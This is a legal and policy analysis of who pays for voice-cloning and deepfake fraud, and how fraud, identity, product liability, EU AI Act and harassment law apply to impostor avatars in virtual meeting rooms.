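- The service makes two million clones a year, and a consent check costs 50 cents per clone. It would prevent ten of the 20 frauds, because the other fraudsters would switch to different software.
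- Each company receives 60 risky payment requests a year, and a call-back costs $5 in staff time. Call-backs stop 90% of the frauds attempted on companies that make them.

| Precaution | Annual cost | Average number of frauds prevented | Loss prevented | Saving after costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consent check only | $1 million | 10 | $4 million | $3 million |
| Call-backs by every company | $6 million | 90 | $36 million | $30 million |
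| Both, with every company calling | $7 million | 91 | $36.4 million | $29.4 million |
| Call-backs by half the companies | $3 million | 45 | $18 million | $15 million |
| Both, with half the companies calling | $4 million | 50.5 | $20.2 million | $16.2 million |

Call-backs save more in total because they work whatever software the impostor used. If every company makes them, the consent check prevents only one more fraud and costs more than it saves. The check is worth its cost if only half of companies make call-backs, and it breaks even at about 83%. These figures leave out everyone a call-back cannot protect, such as a principal whose cloned voice appears in a recording online.

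### Four rules for deciding who pays

#### Fault

Under a fault rule, a party pays if it failed to take reasonable care. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand compared the cost of a precaution with the loss it was expected to prevent. If no company makes call-backs, a provider that refuses to spend $1 million to prevent $4 million in losses looks careless. So does an employer that refuses to spend $300 a year to avoid an average loss of $1,800. A court could divide the loss between them, though many American courts bar negligence claims between strangers for purely financial loss.

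The claim could still fail on causation. The victim would first have to show which software made the voice, often without a recording of the call. They would then have to show that a consent check would probably have stopped this fraudster. In the example, the check stops exactly half of the fraudsters, which falls short of the "more likely than not" standard. Every victim could therefore lose, even though the provider's carelessness caused $4 million of losses.

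#### Product defect

A product can be defective if a reasonable alternative design would have been safer, so a victim could argue that a cloning service is defective because it lacks a consent check. American courts disagree about whether software is a product, but a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over a chatbot to proceed in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025).

This rule concerns the design rather than the provider's conduct, which suits a service that millions of people use in the same way. But product liability was developed to compensate for physical injury and property damage. A company that wired money to an impostor has usually suffered neither, so it could recover nothing even if it proved the design was defective.

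#### Strict liability

A strict liability rule would make the provider pay for every fraud committed with its service, however careful it was. In the example, the provider would adopt the check because doing so would cut its bill from $8 million to $4 million. It could recover the remaining losses and the cost of the check by charging about $2.50 more per clone. Victims would not have to prove carelessness, and the people who benefit from cloning would pay for its harms.

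Only identifiable providers with money would pay compensation, but a fraudster can use free software whose developers are anonymous, abroad or insolvent. The higher prices providers charged to cover compensation would push both honest and dishonest customers towards tools with fewer safeguards. Full compensation would also give employers less reason to make the verification calls that prevent most of the losses.

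#### The cheapest way to prevent the loss

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued for placing a loss on whoever could avoid it most cheaply. In the example, call-backs cost about 17 cents per dollar of loss prevented and the consent check costs 25 cents, so the employer would bear the loss, as it usually does under American payment law. The FCC's action against Lingo, which carried the false Biden calls, follows similar reasoning, because a carrier can check a customer's right to a number before connecting the calls.

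Courts rarely have reliable figures for this comparison, and small changes in the figures can reverse the answer. If the consent check cost 30 cents per clone instead of 50, it would cost 15 cents per dollar of loss prevented, and the provider would have to pay. The answer also depends on the type of harm. An employer can cheaply prevent a false payment, but neither it nor the employee can stop someone from cloning the employee's voice. There is a good case for leaving most payment losses with employers while requiring providers to check consent to protect the people imitated. A legislature could impose that duty directly, so that judges would not have to guess the costs in each case.

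### Europe's new product liability rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, including AI software that customers use online, but exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. Manufacturers are liable for damage caused by a defect even if they were not careless. Courts can presume a defect or a causal link in some cases where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult.

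These rules solve some of the victim's problems but do not help the company, because only natural persons can claim compensation. The directive also limits compensation to death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to certain property, and the loss of data not used for professional purposes. Money sent to an impostor is a purely financial loss, so even a sole trader, who is a natural person, could not recover it under the directive.

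An employee whose colleague made a humiliating deepfake of them might have a claim against the tool's manufacturer if they developed a medically recognised illness, as Lillian Carranza did after the false photo circulated in Los Angeles. The employee would have to show that the tool was less safe than people are entitled to expect, perhaps because it had no consent check. The manufacturer would reply that the tool worked as designed and that the colleague caused the harm. But if a defect also contributed, the colleague's role would not by itself reduce the manufacturer's liability.

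A deceived company has to rely on national law. In France, anyone whose fault causes a loss must generally compensate for it, even if the loss is purely financial. Germany's main negligence provision does not cover purely financial loss, so a deceived company there would usually need a contract with the tool provider, a breach of a law meant to protect companies like it, or proof that the provider intentionally caused harm in a way that offends public morals. The European Commission proposed a separate directive that would have made fault easier to prove in claims over AI, but withdrew it in 2025.

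## An imitation colleague in a virtual meeting room

An immersive platform is a service where people meet in a shared three-dimensional space through virtual or augmented reality. Each person appears as an avatar, which may be a cartoon figure or a close likeness. Because every face in a virtual meeting room is computer-generated, a synthetic face doesn't raise suspicion as it would on a video call. Employees recognise each other mainly by displayed name and voice, and they trust the platform's login. Prosecutors could apply fraud law to an impostor fairly easily, but laws on synthetic media are harder to apply because they mostly concern recordings and realistic pictures.

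### Virtual offices in late 2026

Several well-known virtual offices have closed. Meta ended Horizon Workrooms, its app for virtual meetings, on 16 February 2026. heise online's *Meta Quest* reported that colleagues had met there as cartoon avatars and that Meta was also ending its business programme for Quest headsets. Microsoft had retired Mesh, its standalone platform for 3D events, on 1 December 2025.

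Smaller providers are struggling too. ENGAGE XR, an Irish company whose customers included Bank of America and the University of Miami, decided on 31 August 2026 to seek liquidation. Its revenue had fallen 43% to €1.94 million in 2025, according to *ENGAGE XR To Enter Liquidation After Largest Customer Stops Taking Licenses* (Williams, 2026).

Employers can still hold immersive meetings. Meta directed Workrooms users to apps such as Arthur and Zoom Workplace, and Microsoft offers immersive events inside Teams, its ordinary meeting software. Staff can join from a desktop computer or a Quest headset, according to Windows Report's *Microsoft Retires Mesh as 3D Immersive Events in Teams Goes Fully Live*. These events suit staff assemblies and training better than budget meetings. Microsoft removed Teams' separate 3D view for casual meetings of up to 16 people (Directions on Microsoft, 2025).

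Avatars are becoming much more realistic. Apple's Vision Pro headset already scans a user's face to create a lifelike "Persona". Meta planned to offer its equivalent, Hologram, in early access in the United States from autumn 2026, first for WhatsApp calls made from its display glasses. To create a Hologram, a user films their face with a phone and answers some questions aloud. During a call, an AI model on Meta's servers turns the sound from the user's microphone into a video of that person speaking.

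*Hologram* (Heaney, 2026) describes a demonstration in which a Meta employee called from another room. For the first few seconds, Heaney assumed the picture came from the employee's phone camera. Heaney had met the man only minutes earlier, but noticed small flaws in a Hologram of himself, so a close colleague might be harder to fool than a new one.

A full-body version of the photorealistic avatar is due in spring 2027 with Meta's VR Glasses, which Meta (2026) advertises partly as a workspace. The headset's tracking will help animate the avatar. Photorealistic avatars of colleagues may therefore become common in virtual rooms only after several of the services built for such meetings have closed.

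### Risks that researchers have described but not measured

In *Deepfake in the Metaverse*, Tariq, Abuadbba and Moore (2023) discuss impersonation in virtual games, meetings and offices. They warn that an impostor in a meeting could commit fraud or espionage, and that colleagues who know this may stop trusting one another. In a virtual office, an employee could create a fake version of the boss and use it to give instructions. They argue that this is easier than in a real office because nobody is physically present to be recognised. They also note that deepfake detectors had been designed for ordinary video.

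The paper discusses risks but contains no experiment or count of incidents, so it cannot show how often such impersonation happens or how many employees would believe it. Its example of an impostor in a meeting is a deepfake of Elon Musk joining Zoom calls. Like the Arup fraud, this took place on ordinary video calls.

Evidence on the remedies is also limited. *Technologies and Security Challenges in Metaverse* (Dey, Barradas and Hakak, 2026), a review of research on security in virtual worlds, found that most proposed countermeasures were theoretical or had not been tested in real conditions.

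### A hypothetical case: the finance director in the virtual room

Suppose an engineering company with offices in Boston and Dublin holds a budget meeting in a private virtual room. An intruder joins under the name of Helen Marsh, the finance director. He has used AI to build a lifelike avatar from videos of her conference talks, and he speaks through a clone of her voice. He tells an accounts manager in Boston to pay $400,000 to a new supplier and answers a question about the invoice. The manager, who has authority to make such payments, sends the money. Nobody recorded the meeting, and the intruder was in a third country.

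#### Fraud and identity theft

This is wire fraud because the intruder lied about who he was to obtain money, and did so over an international electronic connection. The offense is the same whether the manager saw him in three dimensions or on a flat screen.

Aggravated identity theft also fits if the intruder knew that Marsh was a real person. Her name is a means of identification, and platforms commonly display a name beside each avatar. If the room showed no names, prosecutors could argue that the avatar was a "unique physical representation" of her. A detailed face scan fits that phrase better than a cloned voice does, though a court might still limit the phrase to data used to verify identity.

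The company would normally bear the loss because its own manager authorised the payment. Its insurance claim could be slightly stronger than if the impersonation had happened by phone. Medidata recovered its money under a computer fraud policy because thieves had made its email system display a false sender, and an intruder in a virtual meeting similarly makes the meeting system display a false director. The insurer could argue that the system belonged to the platform's operator, so the outcome would depend on how the policy defined the company's computers.

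#### Whether an avatar is "image, audio or video content"

Those words in the AI Act's definition of a deepfake clearly cover a Hologram on WhatsApp, because the other person receives a generated video. A figure that colleagues can walk around is less clearly covered, because the headset draws a new view whenever somebody moves. But the wearer still sees a stream of images, and the European Commission's guidelines treat virtual reality as video for marking purposes. A court would probably do the same for labelling. The cloned voice is covered in any case, because it is audio.

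The Act's definition of a deepfake covers only content that AI has generated or manipulated, which could exclude more avatars. A skilled artist can model a person's face from photographs with ordinary 3D software and animate it with motion sensors. If no AI was involved, the avatar is not a deepfake under the Act, however closely it resembles Marsh.

The Act can apply to an intruder outside the EU if people in the EU use the output, as the Dublin staff in the room would. He would have to label his avatar if he counted as a professional user, but a fraudster has no reason to comply.

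The real Marsh might need a label too. If she met a client as a Hologram, the client could mistake the picture for camera footage, as Heaney did. Her employer would then probably have to disclose that the picture was artificial, even though she was speaking for herself. Employees could not tell Marsh from an impostor by this label, since both avatars would be synthetic.

The marking exemption for unrecorded live content also fits this case poorly. It depends partly on whether the people exposed to the content know that it is artificial, and everyone in a virtual room knows that the figures are artificial. A provider could argue that it met this condition even though the accounts manager had been deceived about who was controlling the director's figure.

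#### The removal duty and the NO FAKES Act

The TAKE IT DOWN Act would not help Marsh. The imitation of her was not intimate, and a company's private virtual meeting room is not a covered platform because it does not serve the public.

A social world that is open to anyone and built around users' own content, such as VRChat, is probably a covered platform. If the intruder displayed a realistic naked avatar of Marsh there, the live display could count as a visual depiction, because the federal definition includes images transmitted "whether or not stored in a permanent format". But the platform cannot remove a display that has already ended. At most, Marsh could ask it to delete the avatar file if the intruder had saved one on its servers.

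The NO FAKES Act, if Congress passed it, would probably not cover the budget meeting either, because the intruder did not make the replica available to the public. But Marsh could sue someone who appeared as her at an open virtual conference if the Act kept wording like that of the 2025 bill. That version defined a digital replica as a "highly realistic" representation and included one embodied in a transmission, so she could sue even if nobody recorded the conference.

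### Four changes to the facts

| Facts | Wire fraud | Aggravated identity theft | AI Act label | Law that fits best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifelike avatar; $400,000 paid | Yes | Yes | Required if the intruder is a professional user | Wire fraud |
| Cartoon avatar that staff know as Marsh's; $400,000 paid | Yes | Yes, through her name | Required for the cloned voice, probably not for the figure | Wire fraud |
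| Marsh's own account, taken over; instruction typed; $400,000 paid | Yes | Yes, through her name and login | Doubtful | Wire fraud and computer crime law |
| Lifelike avatar gropes an employee's avatar; no money sought | No | Probably not | As for the lifelike avatar above | Employment harassment law |
| Lifelike avatar tells a team to stop work; no money sought | Probably not | Only alongside another listed felony | As for the lifelike avatar above | Computer crime law, if the intruder broke in |

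#### A cartoon that everyone recognises

In Workrooms, colleagues might have known Marsh as the cartoon with grey hair and a green jacket. An intruder could copy that cartoon without scanning anyone's face. The copy could deceive the manager just as thoroughly, and fraud law would apply in the same way.

The cartoon avatar would fall outside most laws on synthetic media, because nobody would mistake it for footage of a real woman. If the intruder typed his instruction instead of cloning her voice, he might produce no deepfake. A company that replaced lifelike avatars with cartoons would therefore avoid some labelling duties without making impersonation harder.

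#### A hijacked account

An intruder who steals Marsh's password can use the avatar she made herself. The avatar is an authorised likeness, and the only deception is about who controls it. A statute that applies only when someone has fabricated or altered content does not fit this conduct well.

Federal computer crime law covers an intruder who impersonates a colleague to enter a virtual meeting room, because it prohibits accessing a computer without authorisation and obtaining information from it. Seeing budget figures on a virtual whiteboard would count as obtaining information. The case would be weaker if the company had left the room open to anyone with the link. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court treated authorisation as a question of whether a person could enter the system, so the intruder could argue that the company had let him in.

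Hologram could make a stolen account more useful to an impersonator. The version for display glasses animates the face using only the sound of the user's voice. Unless Meta checks who is speaking, a thief with access to the account and a voice clone could impersonate the owner without separate face-swapping software.

#### No money taken

Wire fraud law protects property as well as money, and the Supreme Court held in *Carpenter v. United States* (1987) that property can include confidential business information. An intruder who attended the meeting to learn the company's unpublished results could therefore commit wire fraud without asking for payment.

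The same intrusion is harder to prosecute at a ministry, where the intruder might imitate the budget director and ask a civil servant about a planned tax change. In *United States v. Blaszczak* (2022), a federal appeals court held that a health agency's confidential plans for payment rates were not its property. If the director worked for a US federal department, prosecutors could use section 912, which makes it an offence to pose as a federal officer, but it doesn't cover imitating a state or foreign official.

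An instruction that only causes disruption may fall outside all these offences. If the intruder entered through an open link and told a team to stop work for a day, prosecutors would have to look for a state offence such as harassment or criminal impersonation.

#### An unwanted touch

Suppose the intruder, still looking like Marsh, repeatedly gropes the avatar of an employee in Boston. The employee may have a harassment claim against the company without proving physical contact, because sexual conduct at work can be unlawful if it is severe or pervasive enough. The company's liability would depend on what it knew, how it responded and whether the intruder was a colleague or an outsider.

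Marsh would need protection as well. The employee would honestly report that Marsh had groped her, and other people in the room might confirm it. As with the recording of Eric Eiswert, the employer would have to investigate a sincere complaint against someone who may have done nothing. Login records would be better evidence than the witnesses' descriptions of Marsh's face.

### Sessions that leave nothing to remove or examine

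Removal duties apply only to stored content. The budget meeting left no file to delete, and the harm was complete once the manager had paid.

Investigators can ask the platform for login times and network addresses, but these do not show what the avatar looked like or said. Under the Budapest Convention, the main treaty on cybercrime, one country can ask another to preserve stored computer data quickly, but this does not help if nobody stored the conversation.

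Even stored records can disappear with the service. Meta said it would delete all Workrooms data when the app closed. Users could download some information beforehand, but those with employer-managed accounts needed an administrator to allow it. Williams reported in September 2026 that ENGAGE XR had not explained what would happen to customers' content. An employer in a dispute over a virtual meeting should therefore export the records immediately.

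Recording every meeting would preserve more evidence, but it creates legal and security problems. Some American states, including Maryland, generally require everyone's consent to record a private conversation, and European employers need a lawful reason to keep recordings of staff. If stolen, the recordings would also provide good material for cloning every regular speaker.

The participants' locations create further difficulties because, as Tariq and colleagues warn, an attacker may be in a country where the conduct has no legal consequences, and countries disagree about what is criminal. American fraud law applies to the theft from the Boston office because the manager and the payment were in the United States. Tariq and colleagues are therefore too pessimistic about this case when they describe the lack of rules on applying existing laws to virtual worlds as a significant problem. The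 harder task is to identify the intruder and persuade another government to hand him over, which is just as hard after a fraudulent phone call.

Differences between national laws matter more when nobody steals anything. An insult or an unwanted touch may be unlawful in one participant's location but lawful in another's.

### The South Korean ruling on PLAVE

A South Korean court has had to decide whether attacking an avatar can injure the person behind it. PLAVE is a pop group of five animated characters. Real performers provide the voices and movements but do not reveal their faces or names. In July 2024 a social media user began posting mocking videos and comments about the group, some of them obscene. The performers sued for 6.5 million won each.

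The user argued that the characters were fictional and that nobody knew who the performers were. Judge Jang Yoo-jin rejected that defence on 14 May 2025. The judge wrote that an avatar is "a means of self-expression, identity and social communication", according to Lee in *South Korea’s ruling in Plave libel case reshapes avatar rights*. An attack on an avatar can therefore damage the reputation of the person using it.

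The court also held that a victim does not have to be named if people who know the victim can tell from the words and circumstances who is meant (The Korea Herald, *Is it a crime to insult virtual idols?*, 2025).

The performers won 100,000 won each, about US$70 and less than 2% of what they had sought. They appealed for more, but an appeal court dismissed their appeal on 27 November 2025. It also ordered them to pay the costs of the appeal, according to *Netizen Who Posted Malicious Comments About Virtual Idol Ordered to Pay* (Kim, 2025). Their lawyer said they planned to appeal to the Supreme Court.

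The ruling is narrower than many headlines suggest. *Appeals Court Upholds Ruling in PLAVE Trolling Case* (Kang, 2025) reports that the user had ridiculed the people behind the characters as well as the characters, and that the appeal court relied on this. A claim over an insult aimed only at an avatar's clothes would be harder to make. South Korean law also treats insults as wrongs in themselves, whereas an American court would normally regard "ugly" as an opinion, which cannot be defamatory.

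The reasoning about identification could still help someone like Marsh. Suppose an intruder used her cartoon avatar to make racist remarks in front of 50 colleagues. He could not escape a defamation claim by saying the cartoon did not look like her, because identification in American law also depends on whether the audience understood who was meant. But the PLAVE performers used their own avatars, so the Korean courts did not have to consider what an impostor owes the person imitated.

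### Whether touching an avatar can be battery

Some legal scholars want courts to extend personal injury law to avatars. Battery is intentional harmful or offensive contact with another person. In *Fisher v. Carrousel Motor Hotel* (1967), a hotel employee snatched a plate from the hand of Emmit Fisher, a Black mathematician attending a conference lunch, and said the club did not serve Black people. Although the employee never touched Fisher's body, the Texas Supreme Court upheld a $900 battery award because the plate was so closely connected with him that seizing it was an offence to his person.

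Supporters argue that an avatar can be more closely connected with a person than a plate is, because it follows the user's movements, speaks with the user's voice and may have the user's face. Courts have also accepted indirect contact, such as a thrown stone, and some have accepted contact through smoke. The argument is stronger if the employee is wearing a haptic vest, which turns events in the virtual room into vibrations, because an intruder who makes the vest vibrate has caused something to touch her.

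The analogy is weaker without such equipment, because Fisher was holding the plate and nobody can hold an avatar. A user can also block another avatar or take off the headset, although that is a poor solution for an employee who has to attend the meeting.

Consent is another difficulty. A Chinese gamer complained that other players had virtually slapped him more than 4,800 times, but the game allowed slapping, so anyone who plays it arguably consents to it. American defendants could also invoke free speech, since an avatar's gestures are a form of expression.

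To meet these objections, supporters propose that courts limit the claim to immersive spaces that are not built around violence and to avatars that resemble their users. Courts could also require repeated conduct. The resemblance test would exclude many employees who use cartoon avatars, even though what happens to a cartoon avatar can distress someone who has used it every day for years.

Courts have less need to extend battery to virtual contact at work than elsewhere. Harassment law already covers conduct without physical contact, and victims of the most outrageous behaviour can sue separately for intentionally caused severe emotional distress. A battery claim would be most useful to someone groped once by a stranger at a virtual conference, because a single incident may not be severe enough for either of the other claims.

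### Personality rights and proposals to register avatars

In some states, the right of publicity already protects more than an exact likeness. In *White v. Samsung* (1992), an advertisement showed a robot in a blonde wig and evening gown beside the game board from Vanna White's television show. A federal appeals court held that the robot was not her "likeness" under California's statute, but let her sue under judge-made law because viewers would recognise whom it represented. By the same reasoning, a company that advertised with an employee's familiar cartoon avatar might owe the employee money. The claim would not cover the intruder in the budget meeting, because the intruder was not advertising anything.

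A more radical proposal would give avatars legal personality, as the law does for companies. Owners would register their avatars and set aside a minimum amount of money to pay claims. A victim could sue the avatar without first finding the person behind it, and a court could hold the owner liable if the owner had used the avatar for fraud.

The register and the money could be useful, but legal personality adds little and could do harm. A person who deceives someone through an avatar is already liable for the deception. Separate personality could give that person a new argument for limiting what they owe. Also, if someone hijacked Marsh's avatar, separate personality would let the person deceived sue the avatar and collect the money Marsh had set aside, although Marsh had no part in the deception.

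### Identity checks and their cost in privacy

Tariq and colleagues suggest checking a person's identity, for example with facial recognition, before letting them create an avatar. This could stop an intruder from registering Marsh's face as his own on that platform. But it would not stop someone who later stole her account, and a good deepfake might defeat the check.

They also acknowledge that platforms could use such systems to track what people do. This is a serious concern in virtual reality because headsets collect unusually revealing data. In 2023, researchers led by Vivek Nair analysed the head and hand movements of more than 50,000 players of a virtual reality game. From 100 seconds of movement, their software could identify the right player about 94% of the time. A platform that continuously checked identity this way might catch an intruder during a meeting, but it could also recognise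 an employee who attended a virtual support group that evening.

*Framing metaverse identity* (Yang, Xu and Hui, 2025) proposes two principles that are in tension here. People should follow real-world norms in virtual spaces and keep their real-world rights, but they should also be free to present themselves in ways the real world does not allow. An employee with a visible disability, for example, may have good reason to want that freedom if she prefers not to discuss her disability at every meeting.

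An employer can respect both principles by verifying who has logged in and showing a verified name, while letting the employee choose how the avatar looks. Even if the employee chooses a cartoon, this is safer than a perfect likeness with no verified name.

According to Windows Report, Microsoft has built identity and device management into the setup of Quest headsets for Teams, so an employer can check identity through accounts and equipment it already controls, without a new biometric database. Apple's headset can lock a Persona behind an iris scan that stays on the device. An employer that collects scans of employees' faces itself may need written releases under Illinois law and must meet stricter conditions under the GDPR.

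Stronger identity checks are easier to justify for a ministry's confidential briefing than for a staff party. A platform open to the public should be even more cautious about requiring them, because many of its users have reasons to hide their names from strangers and from the company that runs it. It could verify only the people who want a badge beside their name and let everyone else stay anonymous.

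A phone call is still needed before a large payment, even with these checks. A thief who has taken over Marsh's account may appear under a verified name, but the manager can discover the fraud by calling Marsh on a number the company already had, which requires no face scan.
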